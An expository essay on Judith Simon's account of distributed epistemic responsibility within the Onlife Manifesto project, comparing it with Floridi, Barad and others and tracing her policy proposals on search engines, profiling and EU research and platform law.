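# Judith Simon on distributed epistemic responsibility and the Onlife Manifesto

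## The Onlife Initiative and the question Simon took up

Judith Simon is a philosopher of information technology at the University of Hamburg. In her essay "Distributed Epistemic Responsibility in a Hyperconnected Era", she asks who is responsible for knowledge that people, organisations and computer systems produce together. Philosophers use "epistemic responsibility" for the duties of a knower, such as giving evidence for claims, judging sources carefully and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. The essay appeared in *The Onlife Manifesto*, a book that grew out of a European Commission project of 2012 and 2013.

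During that project Simon held posts at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Vienna. According to the German Ethics Council's *Judith Simon*, she moved to Copenhagen in 2014 and to Hamburg in 2017. In Vienna she led a project on epistemic trust, which the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) funded from 2011 to 2016. The Vienna project began from the conflict between philosophers' usual view that knowledge rests on evidence, not trust, and the fact that people take almost everything they know, even their own date of birth, on someone else's word. Simon added that people now trust technologies too, and that technologies increasingly shape whom else they trust. In her final report, she singles out epistemic responsibility as a particularly useful concept for thinking about these issues.

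### The group and its text

DG Connect, the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology, launched the Onlife Initiative in February 2012. Simon and Ess (2015), in *The onlife initiative*, credit the start to Nicole Dewandre, an adviser at the Commission, and name Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information at Oxford, as chair. "Onlife" is Floridi's word for life in which being online and offline can no longer be told apart. As the project's subtitle, "a concept reengineering exercise", suggests, the members wanted to repair the concepts that policymakers think with, rather than draft rules on data protection or anything else. They took Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) as an early inspiration. Dewandre (2013), in the conference paper *The Onlife Manifesto*, gives the motive from inside the Commission, where officials went on working as if perfect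 knowledge would lead to perfect action, long after the growth of information had made that hope untenable.

In *The ONLIFE Initiative*, a report on the project, Simon describes five meetings in Brussels between February and December 2012, each lasting two half-days. Before each meeting the members exchanged texts of about a thousand words. Nobody had fixed the outcome in advance. The group decided to write a manifesto only at its third meeting and spent much of the last two writing it.

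In *The Onlife Manifesto*, Floridi (2015) names twelve members besides himself: Dewandre, the anthropologist Stefana Broadbent, the media scholars Charles Ess and Sarah Oates, the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, the legal scholars Mireille Hildebrandt and Ugo Pagallo, the neuroscientist Yiannis Laouris, the sociologist Claire Lobet-Maris, and the philosophers Simon, May Thorseth and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Simon also gives the total as thirteen. Dewandre counts twelve scholars, presumably because she leaves herself out. But the preface to the Onlife Initiative's *The Onlife Manifesto* (2015) mentions "15 scholars", while the Initiative's brochure version mentions only "a group of scholars". Floridi doesn't explain the higher number, but perhaps somebody counted two people who took part early on and then left.

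DG Connect released the Manifesto in Brussels on 8 February 2013. Representatives of Nokia, Microsoft, AT&T, Google and consumer organisations gave first reactions, as did politicians. One afternoon session dealt with "responsible research and innovation", the Commission's research policy that Simon criticises in her essay. Springer then published the text as the centrepiece of an open-access book, *The Onlife Manifesto*, which carries a 2015 copyright, although Springer's page dates the hardcover to 1 December 2014. Floridi placed eight short commentaries around the Manifesto, including one by Simon, along with the background note from which the group had started and twelve longer chapters, including Simon's essay. The Commission hosted the work but did not adopt it, and both versions carry a notice that the views are the authors' own.

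Floridi attributes everything unsigned in the book to the whole group, and Simon reports that all thirteen members endorsed the Manifesto. Neither assigns paragraphs to individuals, though Floridi says he suggested the phrase "building the raft while swimming". The passages on responsibility are therefore the group's, however close they are to Simon's interests, and only her signed essay is evidence for her own position.

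### Responsibility in the Manifesto

The group starts from four transformations that it attributes to information and communication technologies. The distinction between reality and virtuality blurs, as do the distinctions between human, machine and nature. Information, once scarce, becomes abundant. Interactions gain primacy over entities, by which Floridi means that processes and networks now matter more than stand-alone things. These are premises more than findings, since Dewandre and Floridi wrote them into the background note before the group's discussions began. Simon recalls that they set off rather controversial debates.

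Dewandre writes that people used to distinguish what is given from what someone has made, and relied on that distinction to tell fate from responsibility. They could hold someone responsible for a bridge, for example, but not for a storm. Dewandre argues that the distinction becomes increasingly hard to draw once sensors and software run throughout people's surroundings.

In §1.3 the group claims that modern thinkers treated ethics as a matter for rational, disembodied and autonomous individuals, and held the designer, producer, retailer or user of a technical product responsible for its effects. Information technologies, it says, call instead for "notions of distributed responsibility", a phrase the paragraph does not define. The contrast is not entirely clear, because responsibility could already be distributed among those four parties. A court can, for example, split the blame for a faulty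 heater between the factory and the shop. If something is new, it must be that blame can no longer be split this way, because the outcome came from how the parties interacted and not from a separate contribution by each. Floridi gets nearer to this in a signed comment on §1.3. He writes that as the technologies advance, humanity appears more and more responsible for how things go in the world, since it can forecast and prevent more, yet specific sources of responsibility become more difficult to identify.

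In §2.1 the members observe that in a time of economic and political crisis it is hard to work out who controls what, when and within which scope, so responsibilities are hard to allocate and accept. They warn that people may wrongly take their idea of distributed responsibility as "a license to act irresponsibly", and that leaders in business and government may feel tempted to postpone difficult decisions, which would reduce public trust. Simon's essay opens with similar cases, including the financial crisis and a customer who cannot find anyone to hold responsible for a dead internet connection. The word "wrongly" implies that each party to a shared responsibility keeps a real part of it. The group does not argue for this, and a bank manager who approved one bad loan among many thousands could reasonably ask how large that part is.

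The group's discussion of power in §2.3 helps somewhat. The group describes online power games in which data manipulation disempowers people, and it demands a fairer balance of power and responsibility among public authorities, companies and citizens. Pairing power with responsibility suggests that a party's responsibility should grow with what it is able to do, which would give the bank manager at least the outline of an answer. But the group does not say this explicitly or explain what a fair balance would look like.

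In §3.4 the group also rejects the idea that some systems are too complex for anyone to answer for. It sees complexity as a reason to re-evaluate the inherited notions of individual and collective responsibility, not to give up on them. The members are concerned with "socio-technical systems", in which people, organisations and technical devices work together so closely that nobody can credit the result to one of them alone. As a rough tool for dealing with such systems, they borrow the economist Friedrich Hayek's distinction between *kosmos*, an order that evolves by itself, and *taxis*, an order that someone constructs. Anyone who intervenes in a socio-technical system has to learn which parts to treat as a given environment and which parts still respond to human purposes. This question is useful, but the answer is open to abuse, since a company might describe its own ranking algorithm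 as part of the given environment to avoid responsibility for it.

In §4.3 the group argues that before people can take responsibility, they must acknowledge how deeply technologies enter into their actions, perceptions, intentions and even their bodies. No one can judge this influence from outside it, so a critical understanding has to develop from within. In §4.6 the members add that people need the ability and the right to direct their own attention, which they call a necessary condition of responsibility, and they ask designers to protect it through default settings. On this view a person can lack the conditions for acting responsibly through no fault of their own. In his commentary in Floridi's volume, Ess adds a caution about the "digitally literate society" that the Manifesto calls for. He argues that people remain embodied and that the older skills of reading and writing still matter,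 because they go with the kind of autonomous self that a robust democracy requires.

### What readers made of it

In *Attention, please!*, a commentary for the research institute HIIG, Züger (2013) reports that about 150 people attended the launch and that the discussion was lively and controversial. She thought the treatment of attention was the most innovative part of the Manifesto, but found many of its claims vague, citing the demand in §2.3 for a better balance of power and responsibility. The criticism seems fair, because an official who wanted to comply with that demand would not know where to begin. The group could reply that it set out to work on concepts and not to make direct policy recommendations, as Simon's report explains. That excuses much of the vagueness, but it is a weaker defense of §2.3, which says what should be done.

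Züger found the group much clearer on the human being as a political actor, whom she describes as a rational and free individual. Her description fits poorly with §4.2, where the members ask policymakers to resist the picture of a rational, disembodied self and to adopt "an inherently relational free self". The difference matters for responsibility because a relational self chooses among possibilities and within limits that other people and machines have partly set.

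Objections came from inside the group as well. The Manifesto recommends thinking in "dualities", pairs whose members belong together, instead of either/or dichotomies. In her commentary, Hildebrandt asks why anyone should describe reality in pairs at all. She argues that the old division of the world into mind and matter still confuses people about responsibility and accountability "in a world of distributed causation", and that replacing exclusive pairs with overlapping ones will not end the confusion.

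Later reviewers were kinder. Morgan (2015), reviewing *The Onlife Manifesto* for librarians, compares opening the book to joining an animated symposium and complains only of some repetition and light editing. Echauri Soto (2016), writing in Spanish for the Mexican journal *Paakat*, calls the Manifesto a fundamental document and identifies responsibility as one of its main topics, observing that as technologies become more autonomous, distributing responsibility among the people and institutions that develop and adopt them gets complicated. The review restates this difficulty but doesn't assess what the group did about it. Kathrin Otrel-Cass later edited a book in response, *Hyperconnectivity and Digital Reality* (2019). None of the three reviewers examines Simon's argument, which gives distributed responsibility a more definite subject than the Manifesto does.

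### Responsible knowing

Simon narrows the problem to processes of knowing. Philosophers were already debating epistemic responsibility, which they mostly understood as duties in giving and accepting reasons. Some asked whether a belief can be justified if the believer formed it irresponsibly. Others asked how anyone can have a duty to revise a belief when people may not be able to choose their beliefs. Simon finds the topic most interesting in the case of testimony, the philosophers' term for what people learn from what others say or write.

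Suppose a colleague mentions the latest unemployment figure over lunch. The colleague should have it from a decent source and admit any doubts about it. The listener should consider whether this colleague is usually right about such things. Both should stop using the figure if the statistics office corrects it. With two people who each have a few duties, it is fairly clear who has failed if something goes wrong.

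Simon objects that this picture covers too little of how people now come to know things. In her everyday examples, people look up a city on Wikipedia before visiting it, rely on a search engine to find relevant pages, and check other customers' ratings before buying a product. In each case, other people's words reach them through technology, which also influences which words they see and in what order. Simon therefore calls such practices of knowing socio-technical, and she thinks the label fits scientific research as much as everyday life.

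The examples differ in how visible the trust is. The shopper relies on other people's ratings explicitly. A person who clicks on the first search result also relies on a judgement, about which page deserves to come first, but does so implicitly and may not feel that they are trusting anyone. The lunchtime questions do not transfer well to this case, because the searcher has no colleague whose record they could consider. The author of the page did not choose its rank, and the engineers who wrote the ranking code have probably never seen the page. The searcher relies at once on the whole system that Simon describes, in what she admits are simplified terms, as code that human and non-human agents write, run and use within a company, an economy and a political order.

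Simon acknowledges in a note that philosophers of social knowledge had begun to write about Wikipedia, blogs and the relation between knowledge and power. But she argues that the standard analysis was still of two people talking to each other, with little attention to the technology between them or to the power that some parties hold over others.

The essay then asks two questions. The first is what it means for individuals who act within such systems to be responsible in knowing, and Simon's answer relies on a distinction between accountability and responsibility. The second is what it takes to enable responsibility in knowing. She asks this from the standpoint of those who design and regulate the systems, which she calls the governance perspective, and proposes changes to European research policy. She recognizes that the two standpoints overlap, since people who use a system also shape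 it by using it, and those who govern one are often part of it themselves. She keeps the questions apart because different duties follow from them. A reader's duty to check a source, for instance, differs from a search company's duty to make checking possible.

Someone who asked only the individual question would end up telling users to be more careful, no matter how little the system let them see, while someone who asked only about governance couldn't explain what good design is supposed to make possible. Simon seems to have worried more about overloading the individual. FWF lists a 2015 conference paper, "Lessening the Burden of Individualized Responsibility in the Socio-Technical World", among the results of her Vienna project.

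## Who can be accountable and who can be responsible

Simon's answer to the individual question depends on distinguishing accountability from responsibility, words that many people use interchangeably. She calls an agent accountable for an outcome if the outcome came from it, so a machine can be accountable, but she reserves responsibility for agents capable of intention. She reaches this distinction through three fields of research, each of which she finds useful but incomplete.

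### What the three fields offer

Simon takes her account of the duties of speakers and hearers from social epistemologists, who study how knowledge depends on other people. Their standard analysis includes little about technology or power, so she looks elsewhere for both.

Simon draws on philosophers of computing for her discussion of technology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. Technical devices complicate this because they affect what people decide and how they decide it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four obstacles to finding out who should answer for the harm a computer system does. The first is the problem of many hands, in which so many people work on the system that nobody in particular seems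 to have caused its failure. Programmers also regard bugs as inevitable, so nobody takes the blame for one. People use the computer as a scapegoat, and companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for what it does. Simon lists these obstacles without applying them, and all but the first look more like excuses people make than facts about computers.

Simon takes her concept of an agent from Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). An agent in their sense responds to a stimulus by changing its state (interactivity), can change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which its state changes (adaptability). An email filter might qualify if it moves incoming messages, clears out old ones unprompted, and alters its rules after the user corrects it. Floridi and Sanders conclude that such agents can do good or evil without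 having free will, mental states or responsibility, and they extend the idea to organisations. Simon welcomes the separation of agency from responsibility, but notes that philosophers of computing had not yet applied this separation to knowing.

She does not mention that, for Floridi and Sanders, whether something counts as an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to consider. The filter appears to its user to change its own rules, but a programmer who can see the learning procedure may regard it as only following fixed instructions. Since accountability depends on agency, the same filter could be accountable under one description and not under the other. Some descriptions serve a given purpose better than others, but somebody still has to choose one, and a company under investigation will have an interest in which one is chosen.

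Simon draws the connection between knowledge and power from feminist theorists. Lorraine Code published *Epistemic Responsibility* in 1987, long before most analytic philosophers took an interest in the subject. Code objects to the philosophers' formula "S knows that p" because S could be anybody, while real knowers have a position in society that affects whom they believe and who believes them. A doctor who discounts a patient's account of her pain because of a stereotype makes a mistake about the facts and also wrongs the patient. Code therefore holds that studying knowledge properly requires doing ethics too.

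Karen Barad adds technology in a theory called agential realism. Barad builds on the physicist Niels Bohr, who denied that the thing measured and the means of measuring it are fully separate before the measurement. On Barad's reading, observation constitutes both. Barad calls this "intra-action", because "interaction" would suggest two things that already existed separately. Barad also holds that agency happens within such an arrangement rather than belonging to any one party.

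Simon sees a danger that if agency belongs to the whole arrangement, the people in it could disown what they did. Barad does not accept this, insisting that recognising nonhuman agency "does not lessen human accountability" and that it calls for closer attention to differences in power. Lucy Suchman, who comes from research on human-computer interaction, likewise locates agency and accountability in the relations between people and artefacts. But Suchman's only guidance on how to be responsible under these conditions is "ongoing practical, critical, and generative acts of engagement". Simon finds this vague, and it would be little help to an engineer deciding whether to approve a software release.

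Barad's physics is the boldest part of this material, and probably what Simon needs least. A person can believe that electrons have definite properties before anyone measures them and still accept that search rankings change what people read, buy and vote for. This everyday kind of entanglement is enough for the argument that follows.

### The argument

Simon doesn't number her steps, but her reasoning goes roughly as follows.

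1. An agent is anything interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and an agent can be accountable for what it does. Neither agency nor accountability requires intentions.
2. Responsibility does require intentionality. Simon leaves this term undefined, but she seems to mean the capacity to have beliefs and aims and to act on purpose.
3. Technical devices, taken by themselves, lack this capacity.
4. A device can therefore be accountable, but it makes no sense to hold it responsible.
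5. Taking responsibility for what one claims to know is an intentional act, and only humans "(so far?)" can perform it.
6. Humans therefore have a duty to take responsibility for how they know, act and live.

Simon borrows the claims about agency, accountability and intentionality from Floridi and Sanders, and presents them as what follows if one agrees with Floridi and Sanders. Her own reasons for the distinction are largely practical. In *RRI, TA und die Frage der Verantwortung*, the slides for a talk in Vienna, Simon (2014) wanted European research policy to reserve a strong form of responsibility for human actors, and to stop people from using shared responsibility to avoid their own. These are good reasons for choosing these terms, but they cannot show that machines lack intentionality, and the question mark in "(so far?)" suggests that Simon considered that question open.

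The last step has a gap in it. A duty to take responsibility does not follow just because nobody else can take it. Simon also needs the premise that somebody ought to. Chartrand, in *Agencéité et responsabilité des agents artificiels dans un monde de connaissances*, draws on an idea from Code that would supply this premise. People today know that Caesar defeated Vercingetorix at Alesia only because witnesses, scribes, scholars and teachers passed the news along for two thousand years. Since memory is poor and people embellish, such a long chain ought to end in what Code calls epistemic chaos. It mostly doesn't, on Code's account, because people have obligations to one another about what they pass on. If that is right, everyone who relies on the chain has a reason to want its members to take responsibility, and to do the same when their turn comes.

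Simon also distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. People can deny responsibility for something they are responsible for, or accept full responsibility for something that was only partly their doing, or not their doing at all. Her example is a minister who resigns over misconduct in her ministry that she had not known about. Simon also distinguishes assuming responsibility from attributing it to someone else. The minister assumes responsibility by resigning, while a newspaper that calls for her resignation attributes it to her.

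For individual knowers, taking responsibility means deliberately accepting the duties to give evidence and revise beliefs, and accepting that others may challenge what they claim to know. They do this fully aware of how much they depend on other people and on machines. Simon and Shklovski warn in *Lessening the Burden of Individualized Responsibility in the Socio-technical World* that a purely individual account of these duties can do harm by ignoring power and fairness.

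Suppose a tenant reads on a website that the local tap water is unsafe, and tells the neighbours. A responsible tenant can say which website it was, listens to a neighbour who doubts it, looks at the water company's test results, and withdraws the warning if they convincingly show that the water is safe. Philosophers have long worried about whether people can choose their beliefs, but that matters less here, because the tenant can decide whether to look at the results even if they can't choose what to believe about the water.

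### The driverless car

Simon illustrates the distinction between accountability and responsibility with car crashes. When an ordinary car crashes, the driver is to blame for negligence or ill will, or perhaps the manufacturer is to blame for a technical flaw. Simon then imagines an unmanned vehicle that meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Such a car might brake when a pedestrian steps out, plan a new route unprompted, and adjust its driving with experience. Simon writes that if it causes a crash, it may be accountable but cannot be responsible, and she doesn't say who would be responsible instead.

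It is not obvious what calling this car accountable adds. In Floridi and Sanders's sense, it means that the crash came from the car's own way of driving and not, say, from a passenger who grabbed the wheel. Knowing this helps investigators decide where to look and engineers decide what to repair. For Nissenbaum, however, accountable people have to answer for a harm by explaining themselves and facing the consequences, and a car can do neither. By that standard, a company that declared its car accountable would be using the computer as a scapegoat, which is one of the four obstacles that Simon cites from Nissenbaum. Simon draws on both conceptions without noting the difference. She could have avoided the problem by calling the car the source of the crash, which is all that her argument requires.

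Simon denies responsibility only to the device in isolation. She thinks people might still attribute it to a socio-technical compound, such as the car together with its engineers, its owner and the company that operates it. She suggests this may make her view compatible with Barad's. But if responsibility requires intentionality, the compound must have intentionality too, and Simon doesn't explain where it would come from.

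Perhaps the intention comes from the people in the compound. In that case the compound is responsible only in the sense that some of its members are, and somebody still has to work out which ones. Or perhaps an organisation can have intentions of its own. Courtenage (2023) points out in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that companies are generally thought to be moral agents that can bear responsibility for what they do. A board may, for example, settle on a safety policy that none of its directors would have chosen alone. *Socializing Responsibility* similarly proposes that several individuals or institutions can together form a single agent that is responsible for an outcome. This would rescue Simon's claim about compounds, but the intentions would come from the board's procedures and not from the car. The compound would then be responsible as an organisation,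 whether or not it had a machine in it, and Barad presumably wanted a stronger claim than that.

Simon also treats two different claims about intention as if they were the same. The first, that responsibility requires intentionality, describes the kind of agent that can have responsibility. The second, that assuming responsibility is an intentional act, describes something that such an agent does. Her own example of a negligent driver shows the difference. The driver has beliefs and aims, did not mean to crash, and may never accept the blame, but is still responsible. If responsibility depended on accepting it, drivers could escape it by refusing. Simon clearly doesn't want this result, since she says that people can be responsible for things while denying it.

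The argument can still hold if having intentionality is a condition of being responsible at all, and the intentional act matters only for taking responsibility. Simon would then have to disagree with Barad, who writes that people are responsible to those with whom they are entangled, "not through conscious intent" but through the entanglement. Simon can agree that nobody chooses all of their entanglements, but not that entanglement is sufficient for responsibility, because the car is also entangled without being responsible.

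### Tracing an answer to its sources

Even if only humans can be responsible, it may be hard to work out which ones are. Chartrand takes the case of someone who asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the date of the Battle of the Plains of Abraham and gets the answer 1759. Siri may have found the date on Wikipedia, but Siri's designers, the computer that runs it and the phone's battery are also among the causes of the answer. If Siri had answered 1755, nobody would have blamed the battery, but it is harder to say which of the other causes would be to blame and which would be only background conditions.

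One way to assign responsibility is to look for the people who had control. A server technician has little influence over what Siri tells people, while those with real decision-making power have a good deal. But large organisations also divide up decisions, and small, fairly normal lapses at several stages of design can combine into a serious failure for which no one is entirely responsible. Chartrand blames the concept of responsibility more than the technology, because people modelled the concept on one person performing one identifiable action.

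Chartrand considers reforming the concept of responsibility so that artificial agents can have some form of it, and cites Simon's essay as a defence of a version suited to what machines can do. Chartrand misreads Simon here, since she allows machines accountability but reserves responsibility for agents with intentions. Her conclusion may have caused the confusion, because she calls for a concept that covers the responsibilities of "various differently empowered agents" and had earlier counted algorithms among the agents. Chartrand also sees the risk that developers would use a machine's responsibility to escape their own, and suggests that those who design and maintain an artificial agent should have a duty to supervise it, as well as to pay for any damage. Simon could accept that duty without granting the machine any responsibility.

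### Responsibility without intention

Floridi had meanwhile been developing an approach that gives intention a much smaller role. *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) starts with a logic puzzle. One person knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Another knows only that the car isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has it, but together they have enough information to work it out. Floridi argues that good and evil can arise in a similar way, from actions that are each morally negligible. In one of his examples, a British bank gave a charity 25 pence for every £100 that customers spent on its credit card. No single purchase made any difference, but the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. To account for such cases, Floridi judges actions by their effects on those who receive them, rather than by anyone's intentions.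 Simon commented on a draft of the paper, which appeared before her essay.

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) asks who is responsible for such outcomes. He observes that intentions do not add up the way effects do. If Alice intends to do one thing and Bob another, and the two things together cause some harm, it does not follow that Alice and Bob intended the harm. If people are responsible only for outcomes they intend, nobody is responsible here.

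Floridi's remedy is to identify the harmful outcome and then the network of agents that brought it about. Every agent in that network is fully responsible by default, whatever it intended, unless it can show it was not involved. Laws, incentives and social pressure then push the agents to behave differently, and the cycle repeats until the outcome is acceptable. Floridi borrows the idea of sending responsibility backwards from the training of artificial neural networks, where a program passes information about an error back through the connections that produced it. He takes the idea of assigning responsibility regardless of fault from strict liability, the legal rule under which, for example, the operator of a nuclear plant must pay for damage even if it was not negligent.

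Two Dutch court cases show how the default can apply or be set aside. Dutch traffic rules allow two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court decided that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily correct the problem. In 1931 the same court had considered a river where at most three boats could moor side by side. When a fourth joined the row, the court held only that boat responsible, because moving would have been much harder for the other three.

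Floridi's proposal conflicts with Simon's essay, which he does not cite. By "responsibility" he now means being the source of an outcome and therefore being open to praise or blame for it. This combines two things that Simon, relying on Floridi's earlier work with Sanders, had separated. It also means that some machines can be responsible, because he requires only that agents be able to regulate their own actions, interact and learn. He would also take a different view of the resigning minister. He argues that people blame leaders for things the leaders knew nothing about partly because there is no better way of allocating responsibility, and he would prefer to spread it over everyone who contributed.

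This would be demanding if applied to knowledge. Thousands of people might pass on a health warning, each making it slightly more alarming, until parents refuse a safe medicine. Simon would ask each person to stand behind their own version of the warning. Floridi would make each of them fully responsible, by default, for the refusals. He grants that this may seem unfair and says that some cases are unfair, or tragic. In the others, he thinks it helps to announce the rule publicly in advance, so that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does too. He also worries that people who face full responsibility may stop acting altogether. In this example, they might stop passing on true warnings too.

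The point about announcing the rule supports Simon's view. A warning makes later blame fairer only if those who receive it can understand it and decide to act differently, as cyclists can. A program might adjust its behaviour after a penalty, but warning it beforehand doesn't make the penalty fairer. Floridi shows that people can be responsible for outcomes they did not intend, which was already true of the negligent driver, but he doesn't show that responsibility makes sense for agents that cannot intend anything.

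Unlike Simon, Floridi offers a way of dividing responsibility among many people. The cyclists and the boats differ in how easily each party could have corrected the situation, and for cases in between he suggests making responsibility proportional to that ability. He concedes in a note that a successful executive is in a better position than a young employee to challenge a boss's immoral policy. By the same test, the company that ranks search results could bear more responsibility than a reader who cannot find out why one page came first.

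## What makes responsible knowing possible

Simon's second question, about governance, is what designers and regulators have to do so that people can take responsibility for what they know. She starts by observing that this is easy in some environments and hard in others. In her view, the difference depends largely on whether people have access to different kinds of evidence, including evidence against what they already believe, and some way of assessing who or what supplied it. For example, a reader who cannot find out why a search engine ranked a page first will also find it hard to judge how far to trust that page.

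The tenant who read that the local tap water was unsafe shows what happens when these conditions are missing. Suppose the tenant checks the claim online, and the search company has learned from earlier clicks that this user likes alarming stories. The tenant finds five more warnings, with the water company's test results far below them, and concludes that the claim is well supported. The tenant checked the claim, as a responsible knower is supposed to, but became more confident without getting better evidence. A neighbour who runs the same search may get different results, and so can't easily see where the tenant went wrong.

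Simon argues that profiling and personalisation make responsible knowing much harder because people may control neither what information they receive nor what information others receive about them. She gives no evidence of how strongly search engines personalise their results. If they did so only slightly, the tenant's problem would be smaller, but it would remain. Even if everyone saw the same list, the tenant wouldn't know whether the first page came first because it was accurate, because it was popular, or because its author knew how to get it ranked highly.

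### How a search engine gains power

Most people looking for a web page start from a search engine, usually one of very few. Simon calls these engines "obligatory passage points", a term she takes from the sociologist Michel Callon. Whoever runs one has epistemic as well as economic power, because the order of the results affects what many people believe.

Simon thinks this power comes from use, not from any advantage a particular engine had at the start. She follows actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats power as an effect of how people and things are connected. She doesn't spell out the steps, but they might go as follows. People choose an engine because it finds what they want. Website owners then write their pages to suit its ranking, and the company learns from users' searches, so its results improve and its rivals look worse. Each search adds a little to the company's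 power, though users don't intend this. Floridi's charity credit cards work similarly, since purchases that didn't matter individually mattered in total.

Even if users create this power together, it would be harsh to hold them responsible for it, since a user who switches to another engine changes almost nothing. Simon doesn't say that they are responsible. Her account also leaves out what companies do deliberately. For example, search companies pay phone and browser makers to make their engine the default, and users can't undo that by searching more carefully. Both points favour the governance perspective, because a regulator, unlike a user, can act on the whole pattern.

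### Simon's criticism of Responsible Research and Innovation

Simon hoped to find some guidance in Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI), a policy the European Commission was preparing for Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020. In a leaflet, the Commission described RRI as a way for "societal actors" to work together throughout the research process so that its results fit the values, needs and expectations of European society. The policy's six areas were public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics, and governance, which covered the other five.

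Simon objected that most of this was professional or business ethics, such as how to hire people or communicate results properly. It said little about the ethics of knowing itself, such as what researchers owe to those who will rely on their claims. She also found the word "responsibility" only twice in the Commission's leaflet, once in the passage on science education and once in a remark that policymakers should prevent harmful or unethical developments. It didn't appear at all in a summary on the European Foundation Centre's website. This is weak evidence, since a policy can demand responsible conduct without using the word, but it does suggest that nobody had worked out what "responsible" added to "research and innovation".

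She proposed three additional principles:

1. Knowing, doing and being are interrelated, so the ways in which people come to know things affect what they can do and what they are.
2. People depend on other people and on machines in order to know things, and those others depend on them.
3. Relations of knowledge are also relations of power, because different agents, including algorithms, have different amounts of it.

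A fourth item reads only "etc". This is unfortunate, because Simon had just accused RRI of four failings, and her three principles deal with only three of them. They omit the failure to support people in assuming and attributing responsibility, which is the subject of her essay. The principles are also considerations rather than instructions, so an official who accepted all three would still not know which research proposal to reject. Simon had made much the same complaint about Suchman.

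The Commission made RRI a theme that ran across Horizon 2020, but dropped the dedicated funding line for science and society when Horizon Europe replaced that programme in 2021. Some of RRI's areas survived as separate requirements. Researchers with Horizon Europe grants must make their publications openly accessible, for instance, and universities need a gender equality plan to get funding. These requirements may have lasted because officials can check them.

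### The practical proposals

In her essay, Simon supports open access because people can't weigh evidence they can't read. She wants schools and other institutions to teach digital literacy, and funders to reward "transparency-by-design", meaning systems designed from the start so that users can see how they work. She also suggests better interfaces, and software that picks out the arguments in a text and shows which reasons are supposed to support which claim.

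On profiling, Simon relies on her fellow Onlife member Mireille Hildebrandt, who wants interfaces that show people, with little effort on their part, how companies are profiling them. Hildebrandt also wants technical methods for tracing how an algorithm works, so that someone can "read" it and contest it. Simon adds that people should be able to "even trick" the systems that may be tricking them. She also adopts the general goals of Ugo Pagallo, whose chapter on "good enough Onlife governance" deals with law, unplanned social orders and design. She doesn't list his goals, and she offers her own proposals as additions to his.

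Tricking a system is an odd thing to ask for, because if a tenant can fool ranking software to escape a profile, a seller of dubious water filters can fool it too, with more money and patience. Openness that helps readers understand a ranking also makes it easier to manipulate.

Many of these proposals also burden individuals with more work. For each service, a person who can see their profile has to look at it, understand it and decide whether to object. Good design would make each step easier, but there would still be many of them.

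### When information becomes a burden

Simon partly corrected this in 2015, in an extended abstract with Irina Shklovski of the IT University of Copenhagen. They argue that information is necessary but not sufficient for acting responsibly, and that a company can even use information to get rid of responsibility.

Their main example is someone installing a smartphone app. The provider presents terms of service or a licence agreement, and by accepting, the user may allow the app to collect data such as the phone's location and use them for various purposes. Formally, the user has received all the relevant information and agreed. But the alternative is often not to use the service at all, and the user faces the same choice with every new app, update and change of settings.

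Simon and Shklovski cite user studies from the preceding decade as evidence that this goes badly. They cite Good and colleagues (2005) on spyware and Felt and colleagues (2012) on Android permissions for the finding that users have little idea what they are agreeing to, and Kelley and colleagues (2012) on people's trouble with the technical language. They cite Shklovski and colleagues (2014) and Mark Andrejevic (2014) for the claim that users grow tired and develop a kind of learned helplessness, in which they stop protecting themselves because nothing they do seems to make a difference. These studies describe older phones. Since late 2015, Android apps have asked for sensitive permissions while running instead of all at once before installation, which makes each request easier to understand but hardly reduces the number of decisions.

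Simon and Shklovski compare terms of service to informed consent in medicine, which they also see as a way of shedding responsibility. The comparison shows a limit to their claim. A patient who signs a form accepts certain risks, but the surgeon is still responsible for operating carefully. Similarly, a company that publishes its terms can pass the work of checking them on to users, and perhaps the blame when something goes wrong, but it remains responsible for what it does with the data.

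Simon and Shklovski propose three remedies in their abstract. The first is intermediaries that do some of the checking for users. A group at Carnegie Mellon University had recently launched PrivacyGrade.org, which graded Android apps from A, for those that treated privacy with care, down to D. The group explained its models and its conception of privacy on the site, so that users could decide whether to trust the grades. The grade reduces a long legal document to one letter, but users still have to know about the site, visit it before each installation and act on what they find. Simon and Shklovski point out that users who don't do this have no default protection.

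They therefore add "hard law", such as binding rules on data protection. They argue that it is reasonable to expect people to act responsibly themselves only when their data has some basic protection. But legislators are often slower than engineers, so the third remedy is technical. Developers can build systems that enforce limits on how anyone accesses and uses personal data, whatever the user clicked. They cite Danezis and colleagues (2012) on profiling users privately on their own devices. Simon and Shklovski think researchers were pursuing the three approaches in isolation and should combine them.

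The combination improves on the earlier essay because two of the three remedies work for people who do nothing. The Onlife Initiative had also asked for protective default settings, but only for people's attention. Neither of Simon's texts provides a way to divide duties when they conflict. On a website with customer reviews, for example, a shopper can judge a review better if the site reveals who wrote it and whether that person bought the product, but the reviewer has a claim to privacy. The site owes something to both, and advice to distribute responsibility fairly doesn't determine whose claim should win. Floridi's suggestion that responsibility should grow with the ability to correct a problem doesn't determine it either, because the site could easily satisfy one person or the other, but not both.

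### The proposals and EU law in late 2026

EU law now covers some of what Simon asked for. The main law on personalised results is the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what users see. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines that use such systems to offer at least one option without profiling. The tenant could therefore switch to a less personal list, but would have to find the setting first. Platforms also have to put the Article 27 explanation in their terms and conditions, where Simon and Shklovski would least have wanted it.

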